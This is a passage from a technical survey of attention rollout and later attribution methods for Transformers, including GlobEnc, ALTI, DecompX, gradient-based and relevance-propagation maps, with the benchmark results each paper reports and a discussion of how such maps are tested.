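With one layer, the weight is spread evenly. After three layers, half of it lies in the first 7% of the text, and after six layers, half lies in the first 0.35%. In a model with *H* layers, residual connections add a spike of (1 − λ)^*H* at the last token, which comes from the one path that skips attention in every layer. In a 24-layer model, the spike is about 0.08 with λ = 0.1, but only 0.00000006 with rollout's λ = 0.5.

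Chowdhury compared the formula with gradients in an untrained 24-layer version of Qwen2-0.5B on 2,048-token inputs. The rank correlation was 0.99, and removing the rotary encoding made almost no difference. The first and last tokens already had far more influence than those in the middle. After training, the highest influence was about 1,000 times the lowest, up from about 100 times.

This is strong evidence that a U-shaped profile doesn't require training, but it doesn't show that the formula describes trained models well. Herasimchyk and colleagues reply that Chowdhury's model is a special case of theirs, with uniform attention and a constant λ. The curve from Chowdhury's model falls steadily from the first token and jumps only at the last, while trained models also give more influence to a broader range of recent tokens. The measured λ is more relevant to someone reading a map from a trained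 model.

Both papers relate their profiles to the "lost in the middle" problem, in which language models find information less reliably in the middle of a long text. Neither tests this connection directly, because a gradient doesn't measure whether a model can find an answer. In Wu and colleagues' small models, accuracy dropped in the middle only if the training data favoured answers at both the beginning and the end, so the architecture alone may not explain the problem.

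Chowdhury also joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, without separators, and measured the gradients again. In the trained model, but not the untrained one, influence had sharp peaks where one excerpt ended and the next began. The trained model had learned to respond to a change of subject, and a formula based only on position can't predict where in a text the subject will change.

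## What do later aggregation schemes change?

Measuring λ corrects rollout's assumption that attention and the residual connection each contribute half, but leaves its other five assumptions unchanged. Some later schemes use better estimates in each layer's matrix but still multiply the matrices. Others trace vectors or scores through the network itself instead.

### Measured contributions in place of weights

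Kobayashi and colleagues had measured, one layer at a time, the length of the vector that each position contributes to another. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, chained such lengths across all the layers of an encoder. For positions *i* and *j*, GlobEnc works as follows:

1. Add up the vectors that all the heads copy from *j*, each multiplied by its attention weight. If *i* and *j* are the same position, also add the old vector, which is the residual connection.
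2. Apply the layer's first normalisation to this contribution.
3. Skip the MLP, but keep the residual connection around it, and apply the second normalisation.
4. Take the length of the result.

As a formula, with N₁ and N₂ for the two normalisations,

cell *ij* = ‖N₂(N₁(Σₕ αʰᵢⱼ fₕ(xⱼ) + [xᵢ if *i* = *j*]))‖

GlobEnc then multiplies these matrices as rollout does. Because it adds the heads' vectors before measuring the length, different heads' contributions from the same word can cancel. In the earlier example, where two heads' contributions from "the" cancel, GlobEnc would give "the" zero, whereas averaging the weights gave it 0.75. An attention sink with a value vector near zero also contributes almost nothing.

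Modarressi and colleagues compared the [CLS] row with gradient × input, which multiplies a token's input vector by its gradient for the correct class and takes the length of the result. The table gives rank correlations for BERT-base on three tasks: sentiment (SST-2), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and hate speech (HateXplain).

| What each layer's matrix contains | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
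|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, half residual (rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Weights, measured residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Lengths, half residual | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Lengths, with the residual vector itself | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, with both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Correcting either the weights or the residual share helps, and correcting both helps more. But adding only the first normalisation ruins the map, even though it is a real part of the network. Both normalisations multiply a few entries by extreme learned numbers, with opposing effects. Modarressi and colleagues suspect that these effects partly cancel, so a method that includes only one normalisation does worse than one that includes neither.

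Multiplying across layers also matters here: the product reached 0.77 on SST-2, compared with 0.41 for the best single layer. GlobEnc is also fast. Computing the maps for all the methods in the study took 5 seconds for 256 sentences, while a gradient-based alternative took about two hours.

The weak point is the yardstick, since all these figures measure agreement with one gradient method. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, instead deleted words and watched the prediction. They also object to measuring contributions by length, for two reasons. Length ignores direction, and because it squares every entry, a few extreme entries can dominate it. Their method, ALTI, measures how close each contribution comes to the complete vector:

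cᵢⱼ = max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − ‖yᵢ − Tᵢⱼ‖₁), rescaled so that each row sums to 1

Here yᵢ is the vector at position *i* after attention, the residual connection and the first normalisation, Tᵢⱼ is the part of it that comes from position *j*, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries. Suppose the new vector at "slept" is (4, 2), so its size is 6:

| Word | Contribution | Share by length | Distance to (4, 2) | 6 − distance | ALTI share |
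|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (−2, 1) | 0.27 | 7 | −1, so 0 | 0 |
| cat | (3, 0) | 0.36 | 3 | 3 | 0.43 |
| slept | (3, 1) | 0.38 | 2 | 4 | 0.57 |

The contribution of "the" points mostly away from the result, yet it makes up more than a quarter of the total length. ALTI improves on this by giving it zero, but it also gives zero to a word that contributes nothing, so the two cases can't be distinguished.

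ALTI then multiplies its matrices across layers, exactly like rollout. It needs no separate identity matrix, because a position's own contribution already contains the residual connection. Ferrando and colleagues deleted up to half of the words, most important first, and averaged the drop in the probability of the predicted class. A larger drop means that the method found words the model needed. These are the results for BERT:

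| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Singular or plural verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.076 | 0.108 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.118 | 0.251 |
| Gradient × input | 0.199 | 0.197 | 0.081 | 0.279 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.111 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.255 | 0.372 |

ALTI's drop is three to four times rollout's on every dataset, including IMDB and Yelp, which contain longer reviews. A second table in the paper gives ALTI 0.221 on Yelp, which is still the highest value. ALTI also did best in the opposite test, which keeps only the most important words and checks whether the prediction changes.

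GlobEnc's correlation of 0.77 is with gradient × input, which itself reaches only 0.199 on SST-2. A method that matched gradient × input perfectly would still be well behind ALTI.

Most of ALTI's gain comes from measuring distance instead of length. With ordinary squared distances, it still scores 0.300 on SST-2. Adding the second normalisation made a negligible difference, so ALTI's distances seem less sensitive than lengths to the extreme entries that harmed GlobEnc's intermediate version.

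Ferrando and colleagues also ran ALTI on ten copies of BERT with different starting weights, and its maps varied less across the copies than the gradient maps did. This is weaker evidence, since a method that didn't use the model at all would give identical maps. ALTI leaves out the MLP and the classifier, so it gives the same map for every class.

### Carrying the vectors through the network

GlobEnc and ALTI reduce each contribution to a single number at the end of every layer, which discards information the next layer needs. In the earlier four-head example, suppose "the" and "slept" contribute (2, 0) and (0, 2) to the vector at "cat". Both reduce to the same number, so any product of matrices must split later attention to "cat" evenly between them, even if the later head reads only the first entry.

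Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, keep the two vectors apart. They write the vector at each position as a sum with one part for every input token,

xᵢ = xᵢ←₁ + xᵢ←₂ + … + xᵢ←ₙ

and send every part through every layer. In the attention step, the part at position *i* that comes from token *k* becomes

Σₕ Σⱼ αʰᵢⱼ fₕ(xⱼ←ₖ)

so each head acts on the parts themselves. The remaining steps are:

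1. Add the old parts (the residual connection) and apply the normalisation to each.
2. In the MLP, multiply each entry of every part by the activation's output divided by its input. Kobayashi and colleagues arrived at the same factor through integrated gradients.
3. Divide the constants that the layer adds among the tokens, giving more to those whose parts are most closely aligned with them.
4. After the last layer, send the parts at [CLS] through the classifier.

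For each class, DecompX gives every token a signed number, and these numbers add up to the model's score for that class. Suppose a classifier's score for "positive review" is the first entry of the final vector minus the second. If "good" contributed (2, 0) to that vector and "not" contributed (0, 3), DecompX gives them +2 and −3.

DecompX stores *n* vectors at each of *n* positions, while the model stores only one per position, so memory grows with the square of the text's length. It also takes the attention weights as given. In the induction example, the first "the" determines where the head attends, but DecompX attributes to that word only what the heads copied from it.

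Modarressi and colleagues masked increasing shares of the words, starting with the most important, and averaged the drop in the predicted class's probability over the shares. QNLI is the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question. The last two rows show DecompX with one component removed.

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
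| GlobEnc with the MLP added | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| DecompX without the MLP | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| DecompX without the classifier | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

DecompX leads by a wide margin on all four datasets. When Modarressi and colleagues kept only the 10% of words it ranked highest, accuracy on SST-2 fell by just 2.6 points, from 92.9% to 90.3%.

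The DecompX paper calls rollout the most important weakness of the earlier methods, but its results suggest that the missing classifier matters more. Removing the classifier hurts DecompX more than removing the MLP does on every dataset. Without the classifier, DecompX's main difference from GlobEnc with the MLP is that it carries the vectors through the layers, and this version scores higher on three datasets but lower on SST-2. Carrying the vectors therefore helps, though less than the paper's main comparison suggests.

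The test also favours methods with signed scores. Masking a word that counts against the predicted class raises that class's probability. DecompX can rank such words last, while GlobEnc and ALTI can't distinguish them from words that support the prediction.

All these tests used encoders of BERT-base size. Modarressi and colleagues did not evaluate GPT-2 or larger models, for lack of computing resources.

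### A separate map for each output

Gradients offer another way to make a map specific to one output, and they work with ordinary rollout. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, describe the simpler of their two methods, which other papers call GAE. For a chosen class, it works in three steps:

1. For every attention weight, compute the gradient of the class score, which is how fast the score would rise if that weight grew.
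2. Multiply each weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero, and average over the heads: Ā = average over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺, where ⊙ multiplies cell by cell and ⁺ keeps the positive part.
3. Start with R equal to the identity matrix and update it at every layer, from the first to the last: R ← R + ĀR.

The gradient also accounts for the value vectors, which rollout ignores. The gradient for an attention weight is the dot product of the value vector that the weight multiplies and the direction that raises the class score. If a sink's value vector is zero, the gradient for any attention weight on it is also zero, and the sink disappears from the map.

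In a photograph of a dog and a cat, one attention head might give the dog's patch a weight of 0.8, and a second might give the cat's patch a weight of 0.6. The gradients below are invented.

| | Dog patch | Cat patch |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight (rollout) | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Gradient for "dog" | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Entry in Ā for "dog" | 0.20 | 0 |
| Gradient for "cat" | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Entry in Ā for "cat" | 0 | 0.12 |

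Unlike rollout, GAE highlights the dog for one class and the cat for the other, but it discards all evidence against a class because it sets negative products to zero. It also averages the heads before multiplying the layers, so it can't show which later heads read from which earlier ones. It gives the identity matrix a weight of 1 in every layer, whatever the size of Ā, so it doesn't measure the residual connection's share either.

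The same paper adds update rules for heads that attend from words to image regions or from a decoder to an encoder. The method needs only the attention maps and their gradients.

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) presents the earlier and more elaborate version. This version replaces the attention weight in step 2 with the weight's relevance, computed by layer-wise relevance propagation, which Voita and colleagues used to rank heads. Layer-wise relevance propagation gives the chosen class a relevance of 1 and divides it among the inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the total should stay at 1.

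Residual connections make relevance propagation unstable. If the old vector has an entry of 1,000 and attention adds −999, the sum is 1, and the plain rule assigns them relevances of 1,000 and −999. Chefer and colleagues rescale the two relevances so that neither can exceed the total.

They tested this version on a Vision Transformer. On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they masked 10% to 90% of the pixels and measured the area under the accuracy curve. On 4,276 images with hand-drawn object outlines, they checked whether the bright pixels lay on the object. The last column uses gradients and relevance from the final layer only, with no multiplication across layers.

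| Test, in percent | Rollout | Raw attention, last layer | Gradient × relevance | Gradient × relevance, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant pixels masked first (lower is better) | 20.05 | 23.99 | 17.03 | 18.01 |
| Least relevant pixels masked first (higher is better) | 53.10 | 45.55 | 54.16 | 52.43 |
| Pixels correctly marked as object or background | 73.54 | 67.84 | 79.70 | 78.32 |
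| Overlap with the object's outline | 55.42 | 46.37 | 61.95 | 59.93 |

The gain in the masking tests is 3 points in one test and 1 in the other, though Chefer and colleagues describe it as large. The gains of 6 points or more come from the tests against object outlines, which measure plausibility more than faithfulness, since a model may recognise a dog by its ears alone or by the grass around it.

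The last layer alone outperforms full rollout in three of the four tests, and multiplying across layers adds only 1 to 2 points. Chefer and colleagues likewise conclude that most of the advantage comes from combining gradients with relevance.

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues proposed in 2024, propagates relevance all the way to the input instead of multiplying attention maps. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), some earlier versions of relevance propagation for Transformers applied its rules only inside the attention part and skipped the MLP. AttnLRP adds rules for the matrix multiplications in attention and for other operations that had none.

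In practice, AttnLRP needs no separate bookkeeping for relevance. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes an efficient form of it as

R = x ⊙ ∇̃z

where x is the input, z is the chosen output, and ∇̃ is a gradient computed with modified rules at the activations, the attention and the normalisation. A single backward pass gives a signed score for every input entry. The assumptions now sit in the rules. For an activation, for instance, the usual rule passes relevance through unchanged, and a different rule would produce a different map from the same network.

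### Interventions and learned head weights

Another way to find out what a position contributes is to remove its contribution. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, call their version value zeroing. In one layer, they set the value vector of token *j* to zero, recompute the layer's output at every position, and measure how much each output vector changes direction:

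contribution of *j* to *i* = 1 − cos(xᵢ, xᵢ without *j*)

Suppose the output at "slept" is (3, 4), and becomes (3, 0) when the value vector of "cat" is set to zero. The cosine of the angle between the two outputs is 0.6, so "cat" gets a score of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The attention weights in that layer stay the same.

The recomputed output has passed through the residual connection, both normalisations and the MLP, so the score needs no approximation of them. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) gives this as the main reason value zeroing is more reliable than earlier scores for a single layer, and applies the method to speech models. The drawback is that a text of *n* tokens requires recomputing every layer *n* times.

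Value zeroing uses rollout to combine its scores across layers. Modarressi and colleagues tested the method on RoBERTa and found that it explained the whole model poorly. They acknowledge that this may be partly because they used models fine-tuned on a classification task, whereas Mohebbi and colleagues had used prompts.

Their main explanation is that Mohebbi and colleagues validated the whole-model scores against blank-out, which removes one word at a time. In "The movie was great and amusing", removing either "great" or "amusing" may leave the prediction unchanged, so blank-out can give both words low scores even though the model relies on them. The same criticism applies to the blank-out results in Abnar and Zuidema's original test of rollout.

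Removing several words at once avoids this problem, but doing so for every new text is slow. Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, do the removals once, during training. They delete random sets of tokens from training examples and measure the effect on what the model generates. Then they learn one coefficient θ for each head, so that the attention weights predict these effects:

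score of token *j* = Σₕ θₕ × (attention from the generated text to *j* in head *h*)

The sum covers the heads of all layers, without multiplying across layers. In the earlier example, "the key to the cabinets", one head might give "key" a weight of 0.6 and "cabinets" 0.1, while a second gives them 0.1 and 0.7. With a plain average, "cabinets" scores higher, at 0.40 against 0.35. If training gives the first head a coefficient of 0.9 and the second 0.1, "key" scores 0.55 and "cabinets" 0.16.

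Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that the method is about as reliable as removing tokens anew for each example, even where the average over all heads and layers is quite inaccurate, and that it takes several times less computation. When they used the scores to delete unimportant passages before a model answered questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, the answers improved. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's idea of how the map should look.

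However, the coefficients are the same for every text, while the heads' behavior varies. The backup name mover heads in GPT-2, for example, matter mainly when other heads fail, so one coefficient can't fit them both when those other heads work and when they fail. The method also treats each column of a late map as if it stood for the word at that position. Training can give low coefficients to heads for which this assumption is badly wrong, but it can't correct the columns themselves.

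*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that reason in text about an image. For each stretch of generated text and each image region, it averages the attention weights within each head separately. For a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, this gives 1,152 numbers, which a trained estimator uses to predict the effect of blocking that region. The model already computes the attention weights during generation, so the method can run while the model is still generating text. The researchers trained the estimator only on examples that ended in a correct answer, so it may be less accurate for wrong answers, which are often the ones people want to explain.

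### Keeping the heads apart

Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, keep the attention weights as they are and change only how the heads combine. Their method for Vision Transformers, Rollout FEM, has three steps:

1. For each head number *h*, multiply that head's maps across all the layers, adding the identity matrix to each: Rₕ = (A_L,ₕ + I) … (A₁,ₕ + I).
2. In each product, compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of all the entries. Entries of at least μ + Kσ become 1 and the rest become 0, where K is a number that the user chooses.
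3. Multiply each filtered map by the largest entry of its Rₕ, and add up the maps.

If one head's entries have a mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.004, then with K = 1 the filter keeps every entry of at least 0.009. Entries of 0.010 and 0.030 both become 1. A head that spreads its weight evenly contributes little, whereas in an average it would dilute the other heads.

The filter is likely to keep attention sinks, because it treats rare, strong attention as informative and sinks are also rare and strong. The third step then gives the most influence to the heads with the highest peaks. The first step has the problem noted for *EEGChaT*: head 5 in one layer has no special connection with head 5 in the next. A class-specific version multiplies each weight by its gradient before the first step, much as GAE does, but doesn't set negative products to zero.

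Ayyar and colleagues removed image regions in order of relevance and in the reverse order, and scored each method by the gap between the two results, so a higher score is better. On 5,000 ImageNet images, AttnLRP scored 8.69, the class-specific version 8.33 and the plain version 8.05. Rollout and the other methods reached at most 7.90, and a random map got 0.02. The improvement over rollout is modest, and on SALICON, a set of images with several objects each, it almost disappears in a test that reveals the most relevant pixels first (0.518 compared with 0.517).

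They also compared the maps with records of where people looked in photographs of Mexican buildings. The class-specific version came closest, with a similarity of 0.67, and AttnLRP was last of the seven methods at 0.55. But on the same dataset, AttnLRP was a close second in the test that compares the two orders of removal, with 0.90 against 0.92. In the test that reveals the most relevant pixels first, it was last again, at 0.55, while the others scored between 0.82 and 0.88. Its rank depends on the test, even among tests that don't use human judgement.

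Filtering costs almost nothing, as the running times for one image show:

| Method | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.011 |
| Rollout FEM | 0.012 |
| Rollout FEM, class-specific | 0.030 |
| AttnLRP | 0.090 |
| Gradient × relevance | 0.182 |

### Which assumptions remain

The table shows how each scheme handles rollout's six assumptions. "Partly" usually means the scheme corrects the assumption within a layer but reintroduces it when multiplying the layers, or covers only some of the components. A dash means the scheme doesn't build layer matrices, so the assumption doesn't arise in that form.

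| Scheme | Weight equals share | Heads interchangeable | Half residual | MLP and normalisation ignored | Contributions only add up | One map for all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout with measured λ | kept | kept | replaced | kept | kept | kept |
| GlobEnc | replaced | partly | replaced | partly | partly | kept |
| ALTI | replaced | partly | replaced | partly | partly | kept |
| Value zeroing | replaced | partly | replaced | replaced | partly | kept |
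| DecompX | replaced | replaced | replaced | replaced | replaced | replaced |
| Gradient × relevance | replaced | partly | partly | partly | partly | replaced |
| GAE | replaced | partly | partly | partly | partly | replaced |
| AttnLRP | replaced | replaced | replaced | replaced | replaced | replaced |
| Learned head weights | partly | replaced | — | — | partly | partly |
| Rollout FEM | kept | partly | kept | kept | kept | kept |
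| Rollout FEM, class-specific | replaced | partly | partly | partly | partly | replaced |

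## How far can the combined pictures be trusted when they are tested?

Correcting one of rollout's assumptions should make its picture more accurate, but this has to be tested. Researchers were already arguing over such tests in 2019, before Abnar and Zuidema proposed rollout. That dispute was about whether plain attention weights explain a model's predictions at all.

### Different weights, same prediction

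Jain and Wallace (2019) argue in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

They tested mainly recurrent networks, an older design that processes a text word by word and updates a memory as it goes. In these networks, a single attention layer averages the vectors from each step, and a classifier takes the average as input. Each text or question therefore has just one row of attention weights, so there is nothing to combine across heads or layers.

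They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two lists rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. For the invented head's weights (0.09, 0.67, 0.24) and blank-out scores (0.01, 0.30, 0.45), two of the three pairs agree, so τ = 2/3 − 1/3 = 0.33. The rank correlation for these lists was 0.5, so values of τ tend to look lower than the correlations in earlier sections.

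The table gives the average τ between attention and two other measures. Where there are two numbers, they are for the two classes.

| Task | Gradients, recurrent network | Deleting a word, recurrent network | Gradients, no mixing before attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews (IMDB) | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| World or business news | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.77, 0.75 |
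| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

The last column comes from a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer, and its attention agrees with gradients much better. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent part of the other networks weakens the agreement, because each vector it produces can contain information from every word in the text. Token mixing therefore occurs in recurrent networks as well as in Transformers.

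To test the second requirement, they kept the trained vectors fixed and changed only the weights. They shuffled the weights at random, and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for questions). In one negative movie review, the largest original weight is on "waste" and the largest alternative weight is on "was". The network's output is 0.01 with either set of weights, indicating a clearly negative review.

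Such alternatives were common across the datasets. The main exception was patients whom the network classified as diabetic. For them, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words determine it.

Mixing could produce this result. Suppose the classifier uses only the first entry of the averaged vector, and the recurrent part has put a 2 in that entry at every position. Any attention weights that sum to 1 then give 2 in that entry, whichever positions get the most weight.

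### Removing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of which words those vectors came from. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. The rescaling keeps the averaged vector from shrinking to a size that did not occur in training.

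Removing the largest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, so attention isn't meaningless. But in roughly 84% to 90% of test cases, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. The tested network's last attention layer covers whole sentences, typically ten or fewer per text, so one might expect each sentence to matter more than if there were many.

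They then removed weights in ranked order, highest first, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared the attention ranking with one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In all 16 models that mixed information between positions before the final attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. The attention ranking still often did better than a random order.

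In models that did not mix information between words, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Models that mixed only close neighbours needed fewer removals than recurrent ones. Serrano and Smith's results therefore point to mixing as the cause, as Jain and Wallace's do, although Serrano and Smith did not examine the original words in their test.

### Could a model have learned the other weights?

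Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them. A trained network uses the same parameters for every text, so its weights can't be set independently for each one. A different attention map is therefore a serious alternative explanation only if some trained model would produce it. Jain and Wallace concede that the attention layer might assign low probability to their alternative weights.

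A fairer test trains a complete second model to make the same predictions as the first while attending as differently as possible. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) repeated this kind of test and produced different attention on classification tasks, but not on question answering or on judging whether one sentence follows from another. A failed search doesn't prove that no alternative exists, but Jain and Wallace had found alternatives on these tasks by changing the attention weights directly.

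Training also affects how much a model depends on its attention weights. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) trained recurrent classifiers on a second task, filling in hidden words. The table shows how many points the classifiers lost when their attention weights were permuted.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | With hidden-word training |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 14.1 | 66.0 |
| Sentiment of sentences | 5.0 | 15.6 |
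| News topics | 3.9 | 6.6 |

It was also harder for a second model to imitate these classifiers while using different attention, on every dataset but one. One plausible reason is that predicting hidden words makes the vectors at different positions more distinct, so it matters more which vectors the classifier receives.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection is a good answer to the claim that any heat map would have done equally well. It doesn't apply to the weak correlations, because those use the weights that the model actually computed. It is also a weak objection to Serrano and Smith's work, because they changed weights only to find out what each vector contributed.

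### What carries over to Transformers?

The numbers from 2019 don't apply directly to Transformers. Serrano and Smith point out that models with several heads, or with self-attention, could behave differently. In their networks and Jain and Wallace's, the classifier receives only information that has passed through the final attention layer. In a Transformer, information can also bypass each attention layer through the residual connection, so changing one head's weights may affect the output even less.

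The explanation for the numbers applies to Transformers better than the numbers themselves do. Attention agreed with other measures when each vector represented one word, but much less when an earlier part of the network had mixed information from different words. A Transformer does this mixing in every layer, so we should expect its first maps to be the most informative about words. Abnar and Zuidema's correlations for raw attention are highest at layer 1, which fits this expectation.

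Rollout is designed to account for mixing, so evidence against raw weights isn't direct evidence against rollout. Later papers don't always keep the two separate. For example, Rahimi and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace for the claim that rollout doesn't measure how much a position contributes to the prediction. The claim is right, since rollout never uses the prediction, but Jain and Wallace tested neither rollout nor a Transformer.

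### Equally good models with different maps

Even a map that describes its model correctly may not reveal the algorithm behind a task. Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied this with Dyck languages, whose strings are correctly nested brackets of several types, such as "([])" but not "([)]".

A programmer would solve the task with a stack, a list of the brackets still open. After "([]", the square pair is closed, so only the round bracket can close next. If a Transformer worked like a stack, we would expect it to attend to "(" and ignore the rest.

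An attention head can do its job even if its map looks wrong to anyone expecting a stack. Suppose a head gives "(" a weight of 0.5 and the square brackets "[" and "]" a weight of 0.25 each, and the square brackets' value vectors are exact opposites. The square brackets cancel, so the head passes on information from "(" alone, at half strength.

Wen and colleagues proved that a balance condition on attention is necessary and sufficient for a two-layer Transformer with a very simple first layer to predict optimally at any length. Both stack-like and quite different attention patterns can solve the task, and the models they trained typically didn't show the exact stack pattern. Models trained to be more balanced did better on longer sequences, which suggests that balance also matters in practice.

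"Myopic" in the title refers to methods that examine one component at a time. Rollout combines components, but it would do no better in the example, because it would still give half of that head's attention to two brackets whose contributions cancel. The theorem covers small models and an artificial language. It also doesn't show that any attention map misrepresents the model it came from, since two models can solve the same task in different ways.

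### Rollout in an outside comparison

Most of the rankings in the previous section come from researchers introducing their own method. GlobEnc, ALTI and DecompX each came first in the paper that proposed it. Comparisons by other researchers are stronger evidence because those researchers have less reason to choose a test that favours one method.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, published in May 2026, is one such comparison, although it also tests its own hypothesis that an explanation works better when it uses the parts of a network that carry information to the decision. The task was to sort maps of silicon wafers, which mark each chip as working or faulty, into nine classes by their pattern of faults.

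Rollout was used to explain ViT-Tiny, a Vision Transformer with 12 layers of 3 heads. Grad-CAM was used for Swin-Tiny, the Transformer with local windows, and for ResNet18 and DenseNet121, which are convolutional networks (they slide small filters across the picture). Grad-CAM takes a network's last grid of features, weights each feature by how strongly the class score responds to it, and adds up the results.

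The deletion score measures how fast the predicted class loses probability as the test removes pixels, starting with the brightest in the heat map. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and lower is better. If the probability starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 as each third of the pixels is removed, the area is about 0.33. If it falls to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 instead, the area is about 0.67.

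Over three training runs, rollout scored 0.211, compared with 0.432 for Swin-Tiny, 0.495 for ResNet18 and 0.525 for DenseNet121. Rollout had the lowest score in eight of the nine classes. The next table adds three checks, each from a single run per network.

| Network and method | Deletion, pixels set to zero | Same, random order | Same, RISE | Deletion, pixels blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
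| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

RISE covers random parts of the image, 4,000 times here, and averages the masks, weighting each by the probability the network still gives the class. It uses only the network's inputs and outputs.

### How much of the gap belongs to rollout?

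Each row of the table uses a different network as well as a different explanation method, so we can't tell from the first column alone which one causes a difference in score. A less confident network can score lower even if its map is equally good. If the probability in the example started at 0.6 instead of 0.9 and fell in the same proportions, the area would drop from 0.33 to 0.22.

The heat maps also differ in resolution. ViT-Tiny divides a wafer map into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, while Swin-Tiny's last grid has only 2 by 2 cells, far too coarse to pick out a small cluster of faults. ViT-Tiny was also the least accurate of the four networks, with an average F1 score of 0.747 compared with about 0.85 for the convolutional ones, and it may rely on fewer pixels.

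The audit's checks deal with some of this. Removing pixels in random order gives nearly the same score for every network, so the networks don't differ much in how they respond to missing pixels. The ranking stays the same on the 140 wafers that all four networks classified correctly. With RISE, the large gap between ViT-Tiny and the other networks disappears, which is good evidence that the gap came from the explanation methods.

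But Grad-CAM was a weak baseline. On the convolutional networks, it did about as badly as a random order, and on ResNet18 its maps showed nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for all nine classes. The "less than half the score" result is therefore due as much to Grad-CAM's failure as to rollout's success.

A comparison within one network avoids most of these problems. On ViT-Tiny, rollout scored 0.211, the last layer's [CLS] attention 0.367 and Grad-CAM 0.492. Combining all the layers clearly helped here. Chefer and colleagues also found rollout ahead of last-layer attention when they masked ImageNet images, though by a smaller margin.

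RISE scored far better than rollout on the same network, so rollout seems to miss much of what ViT-Tiny relies on. But the deletion test favors RISE, because RISE builds its map by setting parts of the picture to zero and the test scores maps the same way. The audit takes both methods from the same 2018 paper. RISE also needs 4,000 runs of the network for each picture, while rollout needs one.

### Deletion makes unusual inputs

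A deletion test has to replace what it removes, and the choice of replacement can change the ranking, as the last column of the table shows. When the audit blurred the pixels instead of setting them to zero, ResNet18 with Grad-CAM came first instead of rollout.

Neither replacement is obviously right. On these wafer maps, zero marks the background outside the wafer, so setting a chip in the middle to zero makes a wafer with a hole in it. The training data had no such wafers, so the network's probability may fall because the picture is strange. Blurring changes the picture less, but it can leave traces of a cluster of faults, so a map that marks the cluster precisely can score poorly.

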